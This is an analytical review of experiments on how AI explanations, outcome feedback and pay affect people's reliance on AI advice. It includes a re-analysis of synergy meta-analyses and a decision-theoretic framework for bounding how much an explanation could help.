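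Of the three, only the maze experiment included explanations. Explanations and a larger bonus each reduced overreliance, but the researchers tested the two effects separately, so it is unclear whether pay changed the effect of explanations. Higher pay could strengthen that effect by giving people more reason to read the explanations, or weaken it by leading them to check the AI carefully even without one.

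Researchers can also change what they reward. To test their formula, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people to one of three pay schemes for identifying objects in distorted photographs. The first paid 6 pence for any correct answer. The second paid 3 pence, plus 3 more if the participant had chosen to solve the case instead of accepting the AI's answer. The third paid 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving a case correctly when the AI's confidence was low. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

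| | Correct answers only | Bonus for solving any case | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses strongly affected how often people accepted the AI's answer, but some participants said they chose to solve cases purely for the money, even when they agreed with the AI. A researcher who counted only outright acceptances would greatly overstate how much independent judgement had increased.

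The gain in accuracy from the third scheme is much less certain. The paper reports it as highly significant, but a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 could easily arise by chance. The weighted test seems to greatly overstate how much evidence 60 people per group can provide. Nobody in this experiment saw explanations, so it shows that pay can change a measure of reliance, but not whether pay changes the effect of explanations.

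### What an explanation leaves unsaid

Participants may also fill gaps in the explanation itself. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation doesn't cover. Their 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation, in random order, for systems that estimated the risk of a disease. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave the answer to only one of them.

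One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. It showed, for instance, that glucose mattered most. It didn't show whether a higher insulin reading would raise or lower someone's predicted risk, but many participants thought it did.

| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
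| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures in the last column follow from the paper's regression results. Three of the four are below the 33% expected from random guessing, so people were reading things into the explanations rather than just being unsure. The two explanations that people understood best were also among the most misleading. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't.

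The answer format may explain part of the gap between the columns. "Cannot infer" was correct only when information was missing, and it was always correct then. Anyone who avoided that option because it felt like giving up would do well in the first column and badly in the second. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences between rows may come from how hard the statements were.

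Xuan and colleagues measured understanding and confidence, and had no AI-only group, so their experiment can't show that these misreadings lead to worse decisions. But misreadings could easily have that effect. Someone who wrongly concludes from the bar chart that a high insulin reading must mean high risk may overrule a correct prediction of low risk. Such mistakes would lower the measured explanation effect. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, stating an explanation's limits alongside it. If this works, the same chart could look harmful in a study that omits the limits and useful in one that includes them.

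## How feedback on answers changes the apparent value of explanations

Participants who are shown the right answer after each trial can discover things the instructions left out, such as how often the AI is wrong and how common each outcome is. An incomplete problem framing can therefore become more complete during the session, but only for participants who learn from the feedback.

Feedback on answers can make an explanation look less useful. In the invented flight study where 10% of flights are late, the explanation revealed the base rate, which gave the explanation group a 10-point advantage in accuracy. With feedback, the AI-only group would see only about three late flights in the first 30, so it would start to ignore the AI's warnings and the advantage would shrink.

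Feedback can also make an explanation look more useful. Suppose that when the AI misjudges a flight, its explanation tends to cite something odd, such as the flight number. Participants won't know this is a warning sign until they have seen several odd explanations and found out the AI was wrong. Only the explanation group can learn this, so its advantage would grow over the session.

### How much one trial reveals

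Even a simple fact like the AI's accuracy takes many trials to learn. A common way to model this is to treat a person's starting belief as a number of imagined earlier trials. Someone with no idea how good the AI is might start with two, one right and one wrong. If they then see the AI get r of n answers right, their best estimate is:

estimated accuracy = (r + 1) / (n + 2)

| Answers seen | Best estimate | Range with a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy |
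|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% to 98% |
| 1, which was right | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 30, of which 24 were right | 78% | 63% to 90% |

After one trial, the AI's accuracy could still be almost anything. After 30, an ideal reasoner knows that the AI does better than chance, but can't tell whether it is right 70% or 85% of the time.

Learning when to trust the AI is harder, because each kind of explanation appears in only some of the trials. Suppose 20 of the 30 explanations looked sensible, and the AI was right on 19 of those trials but on only 5 of the 10 with odd explanations. The ranges for the AI's accuracy are then 76% to 99% with sensible explanations and 23% to 77% with odd ones. Thirty trials, the median in the studies that Berger and colleagues coded, are barely enough for a user who keeps count to detect this very large difference.

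Real participants learn more slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people do ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the right answer after every trial and then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next one. The researchers compared each change in belief with the ideal one:

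ideal change after trial t = (result − current belief) / (imagined trials + t)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the table above, the first right answer should raise the estimate by (1 − 0.5) / (2 + 1), or about 17 percentage points. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have under the formula. They may have learned faster than this suggests. The researchers calculated each person's number of imagined trials from answers to hypothetical questions, and errors in those answers would make people look less responsive than they were.

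Participants also carried their belief in the AI from one task to the next. Every 10-point increase in belief at the end of a task raised their starting belief in the next by about 3 points, even though the AI was right on 30% of trials in one task and 90% in another.

*The Belief Update Gate* separates three ways that feedback can fail: people don't change their stated belief about the AI, they change it too little, or they change it but keep relying on the AI as before. A study that records only accuracy can't distinguish between these failures.

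### A re-analysis of 74 studies

The best-known evidence that explanations need feedback is a re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. Ten studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave outcome feedback. Three of them tracked how people's use of the AI changed over trials, and none of the ten varied feedback experimentally.

They analysed synergy, which is how much a person with an AI outperforms the better of the two working alone. They measured it with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference in standard deviations, slightly corrected for studies with few participants. A negative g means people with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

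They also reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two possibilities. A Bayes factor of 4 means the data are four times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A value of 1 favours neither possibility, and a value below 1 favours no effect. By convention, values above 3 are moderate evidence for an effect and values above 10 are strong evidence.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (95% interval) | Bayes factor for synergy other than zero |
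|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 4.0 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 17.1 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.9 |
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 1.4 |

When people had explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94, Bayes factor 21). When they had no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference (Bayes factor 0.59). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when feedback lets people learn to check how reliable the AI is.

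The numbers measure synergy, which compares people using the AI with the better of the AI alone and people alone, so they don't show that explanations help when people get feedback. In the beer review study, one of the ten, people who saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer did four points better than the AI alone, which was slightly more accurate than people alone. But they did one point worse than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The re-analysis counts the highlights condition as a success for explanations with feedback because its synergy was four points, although its explanation effect was minus one.

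The 24 effect sizes also come from very few papers. According to the supplement, only four of the ten papers with feedback had conditions with explanations (Alufaisan et al., Bansal et al., He et al. and Yang et al.). The supplement's counts for individual papers don't add up to the total of 98, so it is unclear how many of the 24 came from each paper. Berger et al. also count 172 effect sizes with explanations in all, 30 more than in the supplement to the preprint by Vaccaro et al.

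With so few papers, anything else they have in common could explain the result, such as how accurate the AI was compared with the participants. Bansal and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used an AI far better than their participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 24 points, yet synergy was minus 12 points. Positive synergy is much easier to achieve when the AI's accuracy is matched to people's, as it was in the beer study, and Bansal and colleagues found positive synergy in every condition with an AI.

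Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by rerunning the analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. The direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. This is reassuring, but statistical adjustment can do little to separate feedback from everything else that distinguishes four papers.

The re-analysis could also understate the effect of feedback, because most studies report an average over all trials, including the early ones in which people had learned little. Berger and colleagues examined three datasets with results for each trial. Participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. The researchers describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

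### Experiments that vary feedback

An earlier experiment of this kind doesn't support the idea that feedback makes explanations work. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues ran it twice, with 800 and 711 people (*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 2021). Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, then reviewed the same couples with an AI's estimate and could change their answers. The first two couples were for practice.

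The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. A third saw no explanation, a third saw a bar chart of which facts affected the AI's predictions in general, and a third saw a chart of which facts affected its prediction for that couple. Half of each group learned the true outcome after each final answer.

The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − AI's answer)

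The weight is 0 if a person ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate. Feedback raised the weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, an effect that wasn't consistently significant. Feedback made people's final answers detectably more accurate only in the first experiment, and the charts didn't detectably change accuracy in either.

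The six conditions directly test whether feedback changes the effect of explanations. The researchers found no sign that it does, for reliance or for accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest change. In the first experiment, for example, feedback could have changed the general chart's effect on errors by between −0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations. These standard deviations are for single answers, which vary more than a person's average over many trials, so we can't compare the figures directly with the 0.60 that Berger and colleagues report.

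The experiment also gave participants little chance to learn from the explanations. The AI was about 79% accurate, so ten scored couples would include only about two errors. The general chart described the AI's reasoning overall rather than for each couple, so it couldn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The result is good evidence that a few trials of feedback don't make these charts useful, but weak evidence about what 50 trials with more revealing explanations would do. However, the beer study gave participants feedback over 50 trials, and its highlights still didn't help.

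Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. They moved past the AI's estimate 21% of the time with feedback and 8% without, and away from the estimate 7% of the time with feedback and 3% without. When following the AI gave people a worse answer than their own first one, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple of estimates, even though one bad result is very weak evidence about how accurate an AI is.

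Ahn and colleagues think these extreme reactions explain why feedback increased reliance much more than accuracy. That is only partly convincing, because they also found that errors kept falling, on average, until people had moved about twice the distance to the AI's estimate. This finding may be partly due to the researchers paying people by squared error but analysing absolute error, which favours extreme answers, as with the flight forecasts earlier.

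A more recent experiment found that feedback strongly affects whether people notice a bad AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with language models as advisers. In the third, 420 students answered science, logic and probability questions, then got AI advice on five of them. The AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about.

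The researchers randomly assigned which students got feedback and which could discuss each question with the AI. Those who couldn't discuss the questions saw only a line stating the AI's answer. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong answer on the fifth question.

| Feedback | AI's first four answers | Answer only | Conversation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 25% | 67% | 42 |
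| Yes | Wrong | 6% | 21% | 15 |
| No | Right | 19% | 38% | 19 |
| No | Wrong | 16% | 48% | 32 |

Among students who talked with the AI, only those with feedback relied much less on an AI that had been wrong. But they had learned how far to trust the AI, not how to recognize a bad argument, so students who knew that it had been right four times were more likely to accept its one wrong answer (67% compared with 38%).

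The last column comes closest to measuring the effect of explanations, since a conversation adds reasons to an answer. Reasons seem to be most persuasive when feedback has shown that the AI is good, or when people have no feedback and the AI is bad. But each of the eight groups had only 39 to 61 students, and the test for this pattern wasn't significant (p = 0.31). The researchers had also instructed the AI to win the argument, which is not the purpose of most explanations.

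In an experiment from *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones whether or not they got feedback. When people feel sure of an answer, they can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback by whether the adviser agrees with them. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by choosing the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong about two of them. Feedback should therefore matter less in tasks where people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

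### When the feedback comes from the AI

Some studies use "feedback" to mean the AI's own answer, shown after the participant has decided. Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, tested whether explanations help people learn from this kind of feedback. Their 573 participants decided whether each of ten street pictures came from Berlin, Hamburg, Jerusalem or Tel Aviv. After each decision, they saw the AI's answer, and a randomly chosen half also saw the parts of the picture that had mattered most to that answer, such as red brick buildings for Hamburg. The AI was 88% accurate on test pictures. Participants never saw the true city during the task, even when the AI was wrong.

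This experiment can't show whether outcome feedback makes explanations more useful, because no participants received outcome feedback. All of them saw the AI's answer, and only the explanation varied.

Förster and colleagues report that explanations helped people learn if they had little prior knowledge, meaning that they had never visited Germany or Israel. Participants rated their own learning in a questionnaire. The 233 people with less knowledge rated the AI's feedback as 0.29 standard deviations more informative when it came with explanations, and people who found it more informative also reported learning more. For the 340 people with more knowledge, the difference in informativeness was 0.03.

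The evidence that prior knowledge matters is weak. The effect was significant in one group and not in the other, but with groups this size, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 0.29 and 0.03 about one time in eight. Having visited a country is also a rough measure of knowing what its cities look like.

The objective results are weaker still. Participants got 5.3 of the ten pictures right on average. Those who saw explanations got about a quarter of a picture more right (a correlation of 0.07), a difference that could easily be chance. The score includes the first picture, which participants judged before seeing any explanation. Scores were also almost unrelated to how much participants said they had learned (a correlation of 0.06).

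Unlike outcome feedback, feedback from an AI can also be wrong. Its explanation then gives reasons for the wrong city, and participants have no way to find out. Förster and colleagues note that their experiment could not separate what people learned from correct feedback and what they learned from incorrect feedback.

### When people can't learn from feedback

According to Berger and colleagues, people learn more easily when feedback is accurate and prompt and they can see the features that predict the outcome. Psychologists call a setting that meets such conditions a kind learning environment, and one that doesn't a wicked learning environment. Classifying reviews with immediate feedback is a fairly kind setting, unlike much professional work.

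**Late feedback** comes after people have forgotten why they made a decision. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples. Some questions never get feedback, such as historical or political ones that nobody can settle. In other cases, people see the outcomes of only some decisions. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

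**Noisy feedback** comes from outcomes that depend on much besides the decision. Someone who follows an AI's advice on a job application and gets no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad. Under the flight study's scoring rule, participants should book a flight with a 30% chance of delay and decline one with a 40% chance. They would need to see about 350 flights of each kind to tell them apart reliably from outcomes alone. Participants in a 30-trial study can't learn the difference from feedback, but the instructions could state both probabilities in a sentence.

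If nothing users can see distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, feedback can teach them only how good the AI is on average. When explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong answers, even perfect feedback on thousands of trials won't help anyone use them to catch errors. A study that finds no benefit under these conditions has found a weakness in the explanation. If the feedback was late or noisy, the same result may just mean that people had too little to learn from.

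The content of the feedback also matters. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which participants received AI advice but no feedback, found no learning overall. It proposes testing three kinds of feedback: the true answer, the AI's accuracy, and feedback on both the AI's advice and the participant's own first judgement. People who are told only the AI's accuracy may learn to trust it more or less without learning whether they do better than it does.

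Researchers often have good reasons to leave feedback out. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted which students would drop out of university, and the researchers withheld the answers to avoid influencing trust in the AI. Withholding them also matches the real task, since a university adviser wouldn't learn right away whether a student will graduate. If explanations helped only with immediate feedback, they wouldn't help the adviser, and a study without feedback would correctly show no benefit.

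But the adviser may have years of experience with earlier students, which a crowd worker lacks. A study can imitate this experience by giving feedback first and then withdrawing it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw the true values in two early phases, the second of which also showed them the AI's predictions and explanations. They then completed 30 trials without feedback. Only one of the three kinds of explanation, counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one, improved understanding compared with no explanation. Because everyone received the early feedback, the study can't show whether it affected this result. But the study does test people after they have had some chance to learn, and in conditions closer to those in which they would use the AI.

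## How much an explanation could help, and how much of that people obtain

When a study finds that an explanation made no difference, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left little room for improvement. If people who see only the AI's output already do nearly as well as anyone could, even an excellent explanation will appear to fail. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that researchers can't say why their results are unimpressive if they haven't worked out how good performance could have been.

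### The best possible score and three values

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which they revised in 2026, Guo and colleagues propose a way to tell a poor explanation from a task with no room for one. They compare participants with an ideal reasoner who knows the whole decision problem. This reasoner's average score is the rational benchmark:

R(V) = Σ π(v) × [the highest expected score of any action, given v]

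V is the information the reasoner sees, π(v) is how often the signal v occurs, and the sum covers every possible signal. The baseline is the best score for someone who knows how common each state is but sees nothing about the individual case:

R(∅) = the highest expected score of any action, given only the base rates

If 60% of reviews are positive and the score is accuracy, the baseline is 60%, which anyone can reach by always answering "positive".

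Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation. In the table, X stands for the visible features of a case, H for the decisions people make without the explanation, and B for the average score of real participants.

| Value | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic: what the details of each case are worth | R(X) − R(∅) | Cases with known true states |
| Human-complementary: what people's decisions don't yet reflect | R(X) − R(H) | The same, plus decisions by people without the explanation |
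| Behavioural: what people gain from the explanation | B with explanation − B without | An experiment that randomly assigns the explanation |

R(H) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only a person's answer to each case. On a task with two answers, it equals people's accuracy if each answer is right more often than wrong. The answers should come from an AI-only group, which sees the AI's output without an explanation. Otherwise, the human-complementary value includes improvement that the AI's output would produce on its own. The behavioural value is the explanation effect, measured in the units of the scoring rule.

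In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before running the experiment. If either is low, researchers should find another task, because the current one can't reveal much about any explanation.

Suppose two studies both find that an explanation raises accuracy by 3 points.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only participants | 84% | 68% |
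| Participants with explanations | 87% | 71% |
| Ideal reasoner | 88% | 88% |
| Room for improvement | 4 points | 20 points |
| Share of the room obtained | 75% | 15% |

In study A, the explanation has produced nearly all the improvement that any explanation could, and further work on it could add at most one point. In study B, a further 17 points of improvement are possible, and a different explanation or more practice with this one might add some of them.

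The same arithmetic makes a null result ambiguous. An explanation that helps people obtain 15% of the room for improvement would raise accuracy by 3 points in study B but only 0.6 in study A. With 100 people per group, and accuracies that vary between people as much as in the beer review study, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 1.5 points. The researchers in study A would probably report that the explanation had no effect, though it was just as good as the one in study B.

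The share is also less precise than it looks when there is little room for improvement. With the same margin of error, a measured gain of 3 points in study A could reflect a true gain of 1.5 to 4.5 points, or 38% to 113% of the room for improvement.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations

Most explanation methods calculate the explanation z from the features of the case x and the AI's prediction ŷ. Anyone who has x and ŷ and knows the method could work out z, so seeing it doesn't change the probability of any state:

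q(θ | x, ŷ, z) = q(θ | x, ŷ)

The ideal reasoner therefore chooses the same action with or without the explanation, and R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). For example, when an explanation highlights the word "my" in a hotel review, the ideal reasoner has already read the word and knows how often reviews containing it are fake.

Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the true state, the first signal can't be worth more than the second in any decision problem. By the same argument, the AI's prediction is also redundant if the AI uses only what participants can see. The ceiling R(X) is then the same whichever explanation participants see, and even if they have no AI.

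Real people can still benefit from an explanation, because they don't extract all the information in a case. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Someone who overlooks or misreads part of the case may find the explanation easier to use than the case itself. Someone who reads the case correctly but chooses carelessly can check the AI by using the explanation to compare the features it relied on with those that should matter.

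Both require some prior knowledge. Someone who knows neither whether "my" is typical of fake reviews nor how good the AI is has no reason to accept or reject an answer because the word is highlighted. They need a direct statement, such as the chance that the AI is right.

The redundancy result doesn't hold when the AI uses information that participants can't see. If a house-price AI's input data includes a nearby motorway that the participant's screen doesn't show, an explanation that mentions the motorway gives even an ideal reasoner new information.

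### A medical example

Guo and colleagues illustrated the measures with doctors who decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient needs a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and deciding against one earns a fixed score in between. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, so an ideal reasoner who saw the X-rays would score that much more per patient than one who saw only the doctors' decisions.

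The explanations marked important regions of the X-ray or showed similar X-rays. Even an ideal reasoner could have improved little on the doctors' decisions by using the explanations alone. Most of the possible improvement depended on information in the X-rays, so the explanations could help only by getting doctors to read the X-rays better.

These figures demonstrate the method but provide little evidence about doctors. The researchers used blood tests to determine who had heart disease, and inferred the biopsy decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' written reports. No doctor in the data was choosing whether to order a biopsy. A crude rule discards some of what the radiologists knew, which makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. Nobody saw the explanations, so there is no behavioural value to compare with the 0.12.

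### Fake hotel reviews: plenty of room

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two experiments with real participants. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people paid to make them up. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. As mentioned earlier, unaided people in this study were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The table shows the results for workers who saw the AI's answer, with gains and intervals from the re-analysis where available.

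| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Gain over AI-only, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AI-only) | 61.9% | |
| Ten randomly highlighted words | about 69% | 7 (3 to 10) |
| Two similar reviews | 69.7% | 8 (4 to 11) |
| The ten words that mattered most to the AI | 72.5% | 10 (7 to 13) |
| A statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 13 |

Explanations had plenty of room to improve accuracy on this task. Half the reviews in the collection were fake, so baseline accuracy is about 50%. The ideal reasoner would score at least 87%, because following the AI's predictions achieves that. AI-only participants scored at least 25 points below the ideal reasoner, and the real highlights closed at most 40% of that gap.

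But the highlights probably didn't help people read the reviews better. People who saw them gave the AI's answer for 78.7% of the reviews. If they had followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would have been about 71%, close to the actual 72.5%. Most of the gain seems to have come from following a good AI more often. This would also explain why random highlights, which reveal nothing about the AI's reasons, produced most of the same effect.

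One sentence in the instructions stating the AI's accuracy could also have provided this gain. Neither the participants who saw explanations nor the AI-only group they were compared with knew how accurate the AI was. People who were told did better than any of the explanation groups. No group received both the accuracy statement and an explanation, so the experiment can't show what explanations would add for people who know how accurate the AI is.

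Even the accuracy statement didn't affect people as it would an ideal reasoner. People who read that the AI was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, still followed it more than people who got no figure. The difference disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% accuracy meant the AI was right 5 out of 10 times.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a summary of the AI's accuracy can improve decisions without helping people verify the answer in a particular case. Such a summary did improve the workers' decisions here, though a sceptic could reply that they only learned to defer to the AI.

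### Beer and book reviews: little gain

The other re-analysis covers the beer reviews from the first section and book reviews from the same study. The table shows the behavioural value, in percentage points of accuracy, compared with people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence.

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
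| Highlights for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Highlights for both answers only when the AI was unsure | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| The same, chosen by a human expert | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The only interval that clearly excludes zero is for a loss. Guo and colleagues find this unsurprising. They calculated how much an ideal reasoner who already had people's decisions would gain from also seeing the explanation:

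R(H, Z) − R(H)

The amount an explanation could help was close to zero for every explanation except highlights for the AI's answer on book reviews. The paper concludes that researchers who had calculated this amount beforehand would have predicted that the explanations wouldn't help.

The prediction would have been correct, but the reasoning is incomplete. R(H, Z) − R(H) measures what the explanation reveals by itself. According to the redundancy result, though, an explanation helps people mainly by helping them use the rest of the case, which it can do while containing almost no new information.

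The task also left room for explanations to improve accuracy. Bansal and colleagues chose unambiguous reviews, so a perfectly careful reader should get nearly all of them right. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right about 89% of the time on beer reviews, which left up to 11 percentage points to gain. This null result therefore looks more like a failure of the explanations than of the task, although a larger gap would have made a stronger test.

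Some experimental evidence supports designing explanations around what people miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an explanation that shows which features contribute information missing from people's decisions. People who saw it alongside standard feature attributions improved more over their unaided decisions than people who saw only the attributions.

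### Room above the base rate and room above the AI

The baseline also affects how much room for improvement a task seems to have. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues had used a more demanding baseline, the better result of either always following the AI or always following the person's own answer. Their ideal reasoner saw both answers to each case and chose between them.

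By this measure, the hotel review task left almost no room for explanations to improve on the AI's performance alone. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's was only slightly better than always following the AI, because unaided people had so little to contribute. The task is suitable for testing whether explanations move people towards the answers of an AI that outperforms them, but not whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone.

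The law-school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' study were more promising, because the AI (65%) and unaided people (67%) were about equally accurate. People with the AI did better than either alone, but still obtained only a small part of the available gain. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and little came from following it more often than the ideal reasoner would. Explanations that helped people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones could therefore have improved accuracy a lot, but merely lowering people's trust in the AI would have helped little.

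### When a language model stands in for people

The theoretic value can be calculated without participants, but measuring the behavioural value normally requires them. In a third demonstration, Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people. Its task was to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, using a sample of that model's text and descriptions of one to five patterns in its internal activity.

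For an ideal reasoner, the explanation's value stopped growing after three patterns. Qwen3-14B kept improving, with gains of 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4 points as the number of patterns rose from one to five. This fits the idea that an imperfect reasoner can benefit from extra detail that an ideal one doesn't need, but people may respond differently from Qwen3-14B.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that people can get much less help from an explanation than it could provide. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. With the same explanations, a language model was right 76.4% of the time, while people did little better than guessing. The researchers then trained a system to write more helpful explanations. People were right 63.8% of the time with explanations tuned to human decisions and 55.2% of the time with explanations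 tuned to a language model's decisions.

The language model's score still shows that participants had room to improve. The model saw the same information they did and scored about 20 points higher, so at least that much improvement was possible. People's poor results with the original explanations therefore can't be blamed on an impossible task.

### Estimating the benchmark from real data

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how often each state occurs with each signal. If the signal is whether an AI gave a warning, they can count how many flights with warnings were late. But if the signal is a text or an image, nearly every case is unique. An ideal reasoner who learned from such data would conclude from a single fake review that its exact wording always means a fake. It would be right about every review in the dataset, so the benchmark would be a meaningless 100%. This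 is called overfitting, which means learning chance details of a sample instead of a pattern that holds for new cases.

To deal with this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and treat each group as one signal. They find the best action for each group on half the data, then score those actions on the other half. They try many groupings and keep the highest-scoring one among those whose scores on the two halves differ by less than a set tolerance, usually one percentage point.

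Grouping cases discards detail, so it tends to underestimate the benchmark, while treating every case as unique overestimates it. The earlier framework used both estimates to bracket the true value, but they can be far enough apart to change how a result is interpreted. If the estimates are 90% and 100%, and an explanation raises accuracy from 85% to 88%, people have obtained between 20% and 60% of the possible improvement.

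An alternative, used by Guo, Wu and colleagues, is to train a statistical model to predict the true state from the signal, and let the ideal reasoner act on those predictions. Researchers need to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on, and its probabilities need to match how often the states occur.

Both methods can fail if researchers split the data carelessly. In the beer study, hundreds of people judged the same 50 reviews, so the data has thousands of rows but only 50 different texts. If rows about one review end up in both halves, memorizing that review will improve results on the check. All the rows for a review therefore have to go in the same half. Even then, 50 reviews is very little data for estimating how language relates to sentiment.

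The benchmark in the re-analysis of the hotel reviews may be overfitted. AI-only participants' decisions were worth about 0.1 more than the baseline, and Guo and colleagues put this gain at about a fifth of the theoretic value. The theoretic value would then be about 0.5, and the ideal reasoner almost perfect. The gain and the fraction are both rounded, and the true ceiling may be that high, but an overfitted benchmark would also make the ideal reasoner look almost perfect.

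Grouping can also give participants an advantage over the ideal reasoner. If they read the full text while it sees only groups, they have more information and could beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' solution is to show participants the same grouped version. They mention composites of similar images as a possibility, but it is hard to see how this would work for a review. In practice, people might exceed a benchmark for text or images, so it should be treated as an estimate rather than a strict limit.

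### Private information and disputed scoring rules

People often have information that is missing from both the AI's inputs and the researchers' data. A doctor who has talked to the patient, for example, could do better than an ideal reasoner who sees only the recorded features. To check for this, Guo and colleagues add people's decisions to the features and calculate the benchmark again. If the score rises, people have used information that the features lack, and Guo and colleagues use the higher score as the ceiling.

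This detects only information that changed people's decisions, and a yes-or-no answer captures little of it. A participant who is 55% sure that a review is fake gives the same answer as one who is 95% sure. R(H) will therefore tend to understate what people know, and the human-complementary value will overstate how much an explanation could tell them. Asking participants for probabilities would reduce the problem.

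People may also disagree about the scoring rule. Doctors disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, and may weigh the two differently for younger and older patients. When there are two states and two actions, they disagree only about the threshold, which is the probability of disease above which a biopsy is the better choice. Guo and colleagues use a mathematical result that sometimes makes it unnecessary to settle this disagreement. If one set of information is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much under every scoring rule.

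They also suggest reporting the theoretic value at whichever threshold makes it lowest:

robust theoretic value = the minimum, over all thresholds μ, of R(X) − R(∅) under the scoring rule with threshold μ

Taken literally, this measure is always zero. At a threshold of 0%, every patient should have the biopsy whatever the X-ray shows, so no information can improve the decision. The measure is useful only over a realistic range of thresholds, which researchers could find by asking doctors which ones they use.

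Sometimes no threshold captures what matters to people. One reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has made their decisions worse if the measure is avoided regret, but it may have told them exactly what they needed to know. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

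### What the benchmark reveals about framing and learning

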